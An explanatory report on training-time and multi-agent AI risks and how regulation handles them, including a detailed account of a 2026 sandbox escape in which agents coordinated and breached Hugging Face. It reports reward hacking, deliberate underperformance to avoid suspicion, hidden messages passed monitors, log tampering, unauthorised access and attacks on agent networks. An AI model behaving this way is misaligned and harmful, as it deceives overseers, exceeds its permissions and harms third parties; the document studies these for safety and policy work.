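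The team had told the model how to cheat and picked tasks that made cheating easy, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training. Three measures limited the spread: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. One plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it has been told not to cheat.

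### Does a model side more with its grader as RL continues?

Anthropic's experiment began by deliberately exposing a model to cheating. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for a related tendency in an RL run that OpenAI had carried out to make its o3 model more capable (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They examined checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, that had received no safety training.

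The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise such statements as a test.

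In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The measure of interest is the difference between the two copies:

gap = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when it rewards honesty

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
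| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in harmless disagreements about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers gave the grader and another party opposing preferences and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The model increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued. When the disagreement was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its preferences changed much less.

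To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned to reward-hack only weakly.

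The evidence that beliefs about the grader came to matter more is stronger than the evidence that the model started lying more. The table doesn't show that the early checkpoint was more honest. Both sets of documents pushed its rate of broken promises well below what it had been before, probably because so much text about honesty brought the subject to mind. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even without the documents. The trend toward beliefs about the grader mattering more was stronger on some tests than on others and comes from one RL run, and the researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested.

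Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a good substitute. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run each mentioned their graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. OpenAI found that by the end of this kind of training, the reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

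More recent models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reward hacking and training for persistence also contributed to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

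A model that pursues the grader's approval is hard to test for safety. It will do well on a test of honesty whenever it believes the test rewards honesty, as Højmark and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Training against the model's bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what graders reward.

### Training that pushes the other way

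RL can also make models behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used it at OpenAI to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from health, science and education. Their model did better on more than 80 percent of over 50 benchmarks than a model that received the same amount of compute without this training. The improvement spread to subjects outside the training, as bad habits learned in RL may also do, and it held up when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

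An outside attempt to repeat this had mixed results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, with 100 training steps of 512 attempts each, about 1 percent of the attempts DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

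In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce specific problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems the team tried and largely preserved general ability. They also outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours, and they worked on benchmarks and in longer conversations that the agents had not trained for.

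These results weaken the case that RL inevitably makes models worse. They don't fully answer Højmark and colleagues, because a reward-seeking model would also learn to score well on benchmarks for good behaviour. Improvement under deliberate provocation is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score, but a model might also recognise the provocation as a test. Later work cited by Højmark and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can still leave some unwanted behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes a different fallback, which is still only a proposal. If flawed scoring is going to teach a model some bad motivation, developers would try to make it a harmless form of reward-seeking instead of, say, a desire for power.

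### Same compute, same scores, different habits

The easiest way to show that RL creates a risk that thresholds miss would be to compare two frontier models with the same training compute and the same scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but different dangerous tendencies caused by their RL. Each published experiment provides part of that comparison.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | Difference in tendency |
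|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model, with and without permission to cheat during training | The tasks, and a very high rate of cheating | 75 to 90 percent less broader misbehaviour with permission |
| gpt-oss-120b before and after training to reward-hack | The base model | Gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points |
| Early and late o3 checkpoints | The RL run, though the late one had more training | Gap on broken promises rose from 16 to 78 points |
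| Jagadeesh and colleagues' model and its baseline | Training compute | Better behaviour on over 80 percent of benchmarks |
| Models before and after Chen, Wen and Kirchner's methods | General ability, roughly | Significant reductions in all ten problems |

Most people cite the o3 comparison for the effects of ordinary RL, but it suits this question poorly because the late checkpoint had used more compute and the training was meant to make it more capable. The Anthropic comparison fits better, since a few words in the training prompt changed how the model behaved elsewhere, and measuring compute would not detect that difference. But the researchers had set up the cheating, and equal rates of cheating don't establish equal scores across a set of dangerous abilities.

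Changing a model's tendencies can take very little compute. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's work, agents trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, which can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a five-millionth of the European threshold. The methods made models safer and didn't necessarily use RL, but there is no obvious reason why making them less safe would take more compute.

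There is good evidence that a model's tendencies can change a lot while its compute and ability scores stay nearly constant. No matched comparison yet shows this happening in frontier models after ordinary RL.

It is also debatable whether this is a new kind of risk. Programs have exploited badly designed scores for decades, and a model can pick up bad tendencies in pretraining. A model that can't break into a network won't do so by accident, so regulators can still use a capability threshold to identify the models whose tendencies could be catastrophic. But capable agents now go through very large amounts of RL, and some can now recognise when they are being tested. When a company decides how much freedom to give a model above the threshold, it should consider the model's tendencies, which the capability score doesn't measure.

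### Audits during training

A law could attach duties to the kind of RL a developer uses, such as RL that scores agents automatically on long tasks. Every leading developer now trains this way, so such a rule would hardly narrow down whom to regulate. It would be more useful for deciding when a developer already covered by the law needs an outside check.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes what such checks could involve. Apollo Research worries mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. If a finished model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is hard to interpret, tests of it may find nothing, but an earlier checkpoint might still show the tendency openly. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this, but thinks it likely enough to justify building the practice now.

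The proposal has three levels of access:

- In checkpoint tests, outsiders test saved copies of the model, or the developer runs the outsiders' tests and returns the transcripts.
- In data inspections, they examine the training tasks, the scoring and the model's attempts, to see whether training actually rewarded bad behaviour.
- In process reviews, the developer shares a record of the problems it noticed and how it responded.

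The last of these addresses a problem the other two could miss. Suppose the coding company sees alarming reasoning in its model, adds some training on nicer-looking reasoning, and repeats this each time the problem returns. Each step may be sensible, but after enough of them the company has in effect trained the model to hide the alarming reasoning. A clean final test would then be much weaker evidence of safety, and only the record would show why.

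Checkpoint tests can run while training continues, so Apollo Research doesn't expect them to delay releases. Data inspections are harder, because they expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently. It hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal. Regulation could make the assessments mandatory, but Apollo doesn't expect that to happen in time, so it concentrates on voluntary arrangements.

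Others have proposed parts of the same approach. The AI Security Institute suggests testing models at intervals throughout their lives, including whenever one overtakes the previous best during training. Højmark and colleagues want developers to audit checkpoints for reward-seeking. The November recommendations from Governor Newsom's administration include independent testing throughout training.

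A regulator could also tie audits to warning signs in training. For instance, if a developer found that a model cheated in more than 1 percent of its RL attempts in a week, an outside auditor would have to examine the run before the developer could use the model as an agent inside the company. The 1 percent figure would be arbitrary at first. The rule would also reward developers for not looking, as capability thresholds can, so the law would have to require them to search for cheating and let the auditor check a sample of the attempts.

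## Whether groups of agents fail in ways that tests of one model miss

An auditor could monitor a model throughout training, find no bad behavior, and still not know how twenty copies of it would behave together or how one copy would interact with another company's agent. The case for triggers based on groups of agents depends partly on whether groups fail in ways that testing the model alone couldn't reveal.

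### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Such failures are more likely when agents learned different conventions, haven't worked together before, or have no time to communicate.

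In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. For example, a personal assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants will be fully booked but half empty. Conflict is more likely when agents hide information from each other, can't make believable promises, or share a resource that nobody manages.

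Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as when two sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. It is more likely when the same few agents interact repeatedly and their training rewards profit.

Some conditions make several kinds of failure worse. In a densely connected network, one error can reach many agents. Agents that react quickly to each other can create feedback loops, and agents built on the same model often share its flaws. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense.

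### Faults that spread and failures with no faulty agent

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). Its paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, considers agents that all belong to one organisation. It focuses mainly on unreliable agents that misunderstand each other or repeat each other's mistakes, and much less on agents that deceive people.

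The claim covers two situations that have different consequences for testing. In one, a single agent has a fault and the group spreads it. Suppose the hypothetical coding model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a message 2 percent of the time, and then forwards the message to every agent it can reach. The average number of new agents that each affected agent infects is:

agents it can reach × chance that each one obeys

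In a team of ten, each infected agent infects an average of 9 × 0.02, or about 0.2, others, so the message soon dies out. On a network where each agent can reach 100 others, the average is 2, so the number of infected agents keeps doubling. A test of one agent would find the 2 percent fault but wouldn't show how much damage it could do. A developer who reduced the rate to 0.5 percent would stop the message from spreading on either network.

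In the other situation, no agent is at fault. Each of the driving models followed the rules it had learned and would probably have passed a driving test in its own country. Strictly speaking, only failures like this can't be found by testing a model by itself. Even then, an evaluator could have found the problem by testing the American model with a simulated Indian driver, but would have had to think of that combination.

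Many real failures mix the two. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after it. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

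A test of o3 alone could have shown that it invents things, but not that the group would keep searching for days. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the problem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

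### Pricing programs and shared fisheries

The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues give about 36 percent for markets with two or three. Both figures come from research by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, so neither independently confirms the other. Assad's team had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software. In their 2020 version, margins in two-station markets rose only where both stations had adopted it, which suggests that the interaction between the two stations' algorithms caused the increase.

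A simple example shows how this can happen without any instruction or message. Suppose two stations each choose a low or a high price every day, and one of them earns the following:

| Its own price | Rival's price is low | Rival's price is high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $100 | $180 |
| High | $40 | $150 |

Against a rival whose price never changes, the low price always earns more, so an evaluator who tests the program this way will see it compete. If the rival instead starts high and then copies the program's price from the day before, undercutting earns $180 on the first day and $100 on every later day. The high price earns $150 every day, which adds up to more by the second day. A program that learns from its profits can discover this by trial and error. A test of one program would therefore miss the collusion unless the simulated rival reacted to the program's prices.

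The German programs were much simpler than today's agents, but Reid and colleagues report that agents built on language models have also reached high prices in simulations.

GovSim, a benchmark by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tests conflict over shared resources. Groups of agents fish in a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or limit pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

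Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If they take 15 tonnes each, 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50. When they try to take 75 again the next month, they empty the lake.

An agent with the lake to itself has a good reason to save fish for later, so testing it alone could make it look responsible. Testing it with simulated neighbours would be more informative. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and had neutral instructions, so the 54 percent figure is weak evidence about current models. But better models wouldn't remove the incentive to overfish. Reid and colleagues point out that a company which restrains its own agents loses out to companies that don't, so whoever runs the shared resource has to enforce the limits.

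### Attacks on live groups of agents

Researchers have attacked groups of agents that had been running for days or weeks. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted on forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. The agents used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5.

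| Attack | Result | What a test of one agent could show |
|---|---|---|
| A message asked an agent to reveal its owner's wallet data and forward the request | All six agents in the test group complied, and the message circulated for over 12 minutes | Whether an agent complies, but not how long the message circulates |
| The attacker got a trusted agent to post a false accusation about another agent | 42 agents posted 299 comments, some with invented evidence | Whether an agent repeats a rumour, but not how large the pile-on becomes |
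| Three fake auditors vouched for each other and asked for private information | Many agents complied | Nearly everything, because an evaluator can play all three auditors |

Two of the three attacks depended on an agent giving private information to a stranger, an ordinary fault that a good test of one agent should find. Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of the attacks, which is true of their full effects. The false accusation is better evidence of a group failure. Comments made the post more visible, which attracted more comments, and agents voted down one that called the thread a witch hunt. A small fraction of the agents adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

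The other study points even more toward single-agent faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks and try to break them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

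Unsafe practices spread between agents in the study, but people started most of the agents' actions, and many of the eleven failures needed only one agent. An evaluator could have found many of these failures by testing one agent with the same tools, memory and exposure to strangers. The study therefore supports realistic tests more strongly than it supports group tests.

### Who can test the group

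A company's ability to test a group depends on who controls the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties over the internet, with no common authority.

The coding company can test its own team of ten agents by deliberately introducing errors and seeing whether they spread. It can't inspect a cloud provider's agent in the same way, and the two companies' agents might interpret a word like "deadline" differently. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared rules should require joint tests, and that the marketplace's operator should provide a place to hold them.

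Joint testing takes much more work as the number of agents grows. Ten companies' agents, one from each, could form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. The agents also behave somewhat randomly, so each group needs many runs. For open environments, Reid and colleagues advise companies either to tightly limit what their agents can do or to have the agents follow voluntary standards that let them check one another.

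Incident reporting has a similar gap. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents for assuming that each incident results from one event in one system. If two pricing programs raise prices together, neither company has a malfunction to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover interactions and harm that builds up over time, and to let outsiders such as researchers report incidents.

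### Could these failures cause a catastrophe?

Most of this evidence concerns lost money, lost privacy or simulated fish stocks. California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Higher petrol margins may cost drivers a lot in total, but that loss does not come from a single incident.

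In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading programs reacted to each other and helped wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. But prices largely recovered that day, and the programs were far simpler than modern AI agents.

Hammond and colleagues describe war games in which agents controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, even from neutral starting conditions. However, the stakes weren't real, and testing one model as an adviser to one government might have revealed the same aggression.

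In another experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitoring model 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. This matters because developers use AI models to monitor other models. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the result shows that they can do it, but not whether they would do it without being told.

Splitting up a harmful job may be the most direct route to catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that people can get around safeguards by combining several models that are each safe. The state-linked hackers who used Claude in 2025 similarly divided their attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests would miss this if every request looked innocent. But people planned the attack, so it is evidence of misuse more than of agents going wrong by themselves.

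No published experiment shows a group of agents causing catastrophic harm after each agent had passed a good test, partly because researchers haven't looked for it. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose examples "at a more modest scale". The experiments establish that groups can fail without a faulty member, but they don't show how likely a very large failure is.

### Would safer agents and ordinary security be enough?

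A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that if most group failures are single-agent faults that spread, developers should fix the faults and no rules about groups are needed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of teams with a planner, a worker and a critic, in which a bad first plan was the best predictor of failure. They agree that fewer failures would spread if agents were more reliable.

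Ordinary security also helps. Companies already limit what each employee can access, require a second person to approve large payments and keep records of who did what. They can apply the same rules to agents. And in mid-2026, few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were deliberately connecting agents across business functions.

Better models seem to resist some attacks. Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions in a simulated marketplace where smaller models were vulnerable. But it reports that even GPT-5 struggled in the larger network of agents. The two tests used different models and attacks, so they don't show that the network caused GPT-5's difficulty.

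The better reply is that conflict and collusion can arise even when each agent does what its owner wants. If a pricing agent raises its owner's profits, making it more faithful to its owner wouldn't lower prices for customers. Ordinary security doesn't help either, because nobody has broken in. Someone has to set rules for the market as a whole, such as fishing quotas or automatic pauses in trading. Many of these remedies are older than AI, so the sceptic could fairly say that market regulators should handle them.

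The sceptic has a stronger case for catastrophic harm than for economic harm. A self-spreading attack or a rogue team of hackers would probably depend on agents that obey malicious instructions or break into systems, and tests of a single agent can detect both behaviours. Those tests would still need to include realistic tools and simulated partners, and the developer would need to know how many other agents each agent could reach.

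### Loss of control inside a company

Safety researchers often use "loss of control" for a model that deceives people or pursues its own goals. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) use it for a situation in which people in a company can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Their definition appears in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

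Under this definition, a company can lose control without any change in its model. For example, its agents might start producing code faster than its staff can review it. This can happen with a single agent too, so the approach is as much about the limits of testing models as it is about groups.

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary AI developer based on real companies' public documents. They used one method, STECA, to look for gaps in a planned system of control, and found that published safety policies name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it.

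In another method, STPA, analysts map who gives orders to whom and work out how each order could fail. One danger identified this way is that an order to shut down an agent could come too late. For instance, if monitoring takes 30 minutes, the coding company's 20,000 research agents will generate about 1.7 billion tokens before anyone sees a warning.

The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary work could gradually weaken safeguards even if nothing breaks. Suppose the agents' restrictions, the code reviewers and the monitoring system each miss 10 percent of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, only 1 harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. But the same managers set the policies for all three and are under pressure to speed up work. If they loosen all three in the same way, the safeguards may start to miss the same changes, and as many as 1 in 10 could get through. A new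 model can also make the safeguards outdated immediately, because the company designed them for the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's records, so they don't know whether these problems occur in practice or how likely they are. They also used language models to suggest some of the possible failures, and FRAM doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards. Still, the approach suggests measurements a regulator could use that no test of a model would provide, such as how long staff take to act on a warning, how many changes each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the security rules have accumulated. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details only to a confidential auditor.

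## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what each trigger would have caught

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a group of its agents, in much the sense that Carlucci and colleagues use the phrase. The agents got out of an isolated test environment on 8 July. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-weight models and datasets. No person had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's security staff didn't find signs of this activity until 19 July.

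### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. As is usual in capability tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and one another.

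Two models took part in the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of it to a research model that it never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and describes it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

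The trouble had started two months earlier, during RL training.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use the shared service to reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator access to the shared service |
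| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI fixes the flaws it has found and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
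| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–21 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; it connects its agents to the breach and says so publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company, broke into a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal, and took over a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

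METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports how many agents were involved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could redact confidential details.

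### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents on the message board were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. ExploitGym had 198 such tasks out of 898, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's technical report says they went to Hugging Face to find solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

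OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

The reward hacking had begun in training. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The high reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the internal model.

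The agents rarely gave up, which made the problem worse. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and thinks this taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

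Agents also persuaded each other to take part in the attack. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover attacking another company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon joined in. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to run experiments for the group. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

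The incident is better evidence of a group effect than most experiments on groups of agents, because the target was real and nobody had set the agents up to fail. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. It can't say how much the coordination helped overall, since agents also got in one another's way. Much of the underlying behaviour, though, came from faults in individual agents. If OpenAI had given one agent an impossible task and watched it closely, it could have seen the cheating and the probing of the sandbox, but not hundreds of agents dropping what they were doing to join an attack.

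The evidence that RL caused the behaviour is weaker than it looks. It comes from OpenAI's own analysis, because METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI shows that cheating increased as training went on, but it has not published a comparison with a similar model that did not have this training.

The evidence that the surrounding system mattered is stronger. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, with no change in training compute.

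The incident shows that agents can jointly attack a real company without anyone asking them to, but a single case can't show how often that happens. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards and unintentionally set impossible tasks, so the rate in ordinary use may be far lower. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

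The internal model was very capable, had been trained with RL that rewarded some cheating, and many copies of it ran with few safeguards. Nobody knows which of these factors the attack required, and one incident isn't enough to tell.

### Rogue agents or management decisions

The incident can be described as a series of decisions by OpenAI's staff, although calling the agents "rogue" makes it sound like something that happened to the company. The staff trained a model to keep going, gave it tasks that no model had solved, switched off its filters and did not run their usual monitoring of its reasoning. They also had several chances to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

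Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have continued "business as usual" despite red flags, and that the METR investigation did not discuss OpenAI's organisational failures. METR had agreed not to cover the company's safeguards or its response. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Calvin compared OpenAI with a produce company linked to a disease outbreak, which had stopped selling its lettuce while regulators investigated.

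OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It says that it should have acted sooner on some early signals, and that the people who led its response in early July didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. It has since set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The management account explains very well why the incident lasted so long, but less well why agents that had already found their flags went on to attack another company. It is still the more useful of the two accounts for deciding what the law should require, because a regulator can place duties on managers but not on agents.

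### Why California did not require a report

Under SB 53, a developer has to report an incident only if it involves a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold and meets the law's definition of a "critical safety incident." Accounts of the OpenAI case differ on why the duty didn't apply, partly because officials said "threshold" without specifying which of the two conditions they meant.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director Jonathan Snow said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This suggests the office based its decision on the definition of an incident, not on FLOP. In the reported remarks, neither official said which part of the definition the hack failed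 to meet.

It is unclear whether the incident met the compute condition. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that public data doesn't confirm whether the internal model was above or below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol either. If Sol was above the threshold, the incident involved a frontier model regardless of the internal model's total.

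The definition of an incident is easier to check against the facts. It has four categories:

| What SB 53 makes reportable | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or similar tampering, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on this scale |
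| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not to make models deceive OpenAI. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

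In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether the incident fell under the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply, but they weren't sure the agents had deceived anyone. They expected materially increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

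The August investigations strengthen the case for reporting. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small ways. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, so a lawyer could still argue that they weren't evading OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI has publicly called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no greater danger.

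New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the same argument could arise there once their laws take effect.

### Why the incident was reportable in Europe

OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that EU law required this report, but only if the law is read generously.

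The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Only harm to property could fit the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act would therefore not have required a report.

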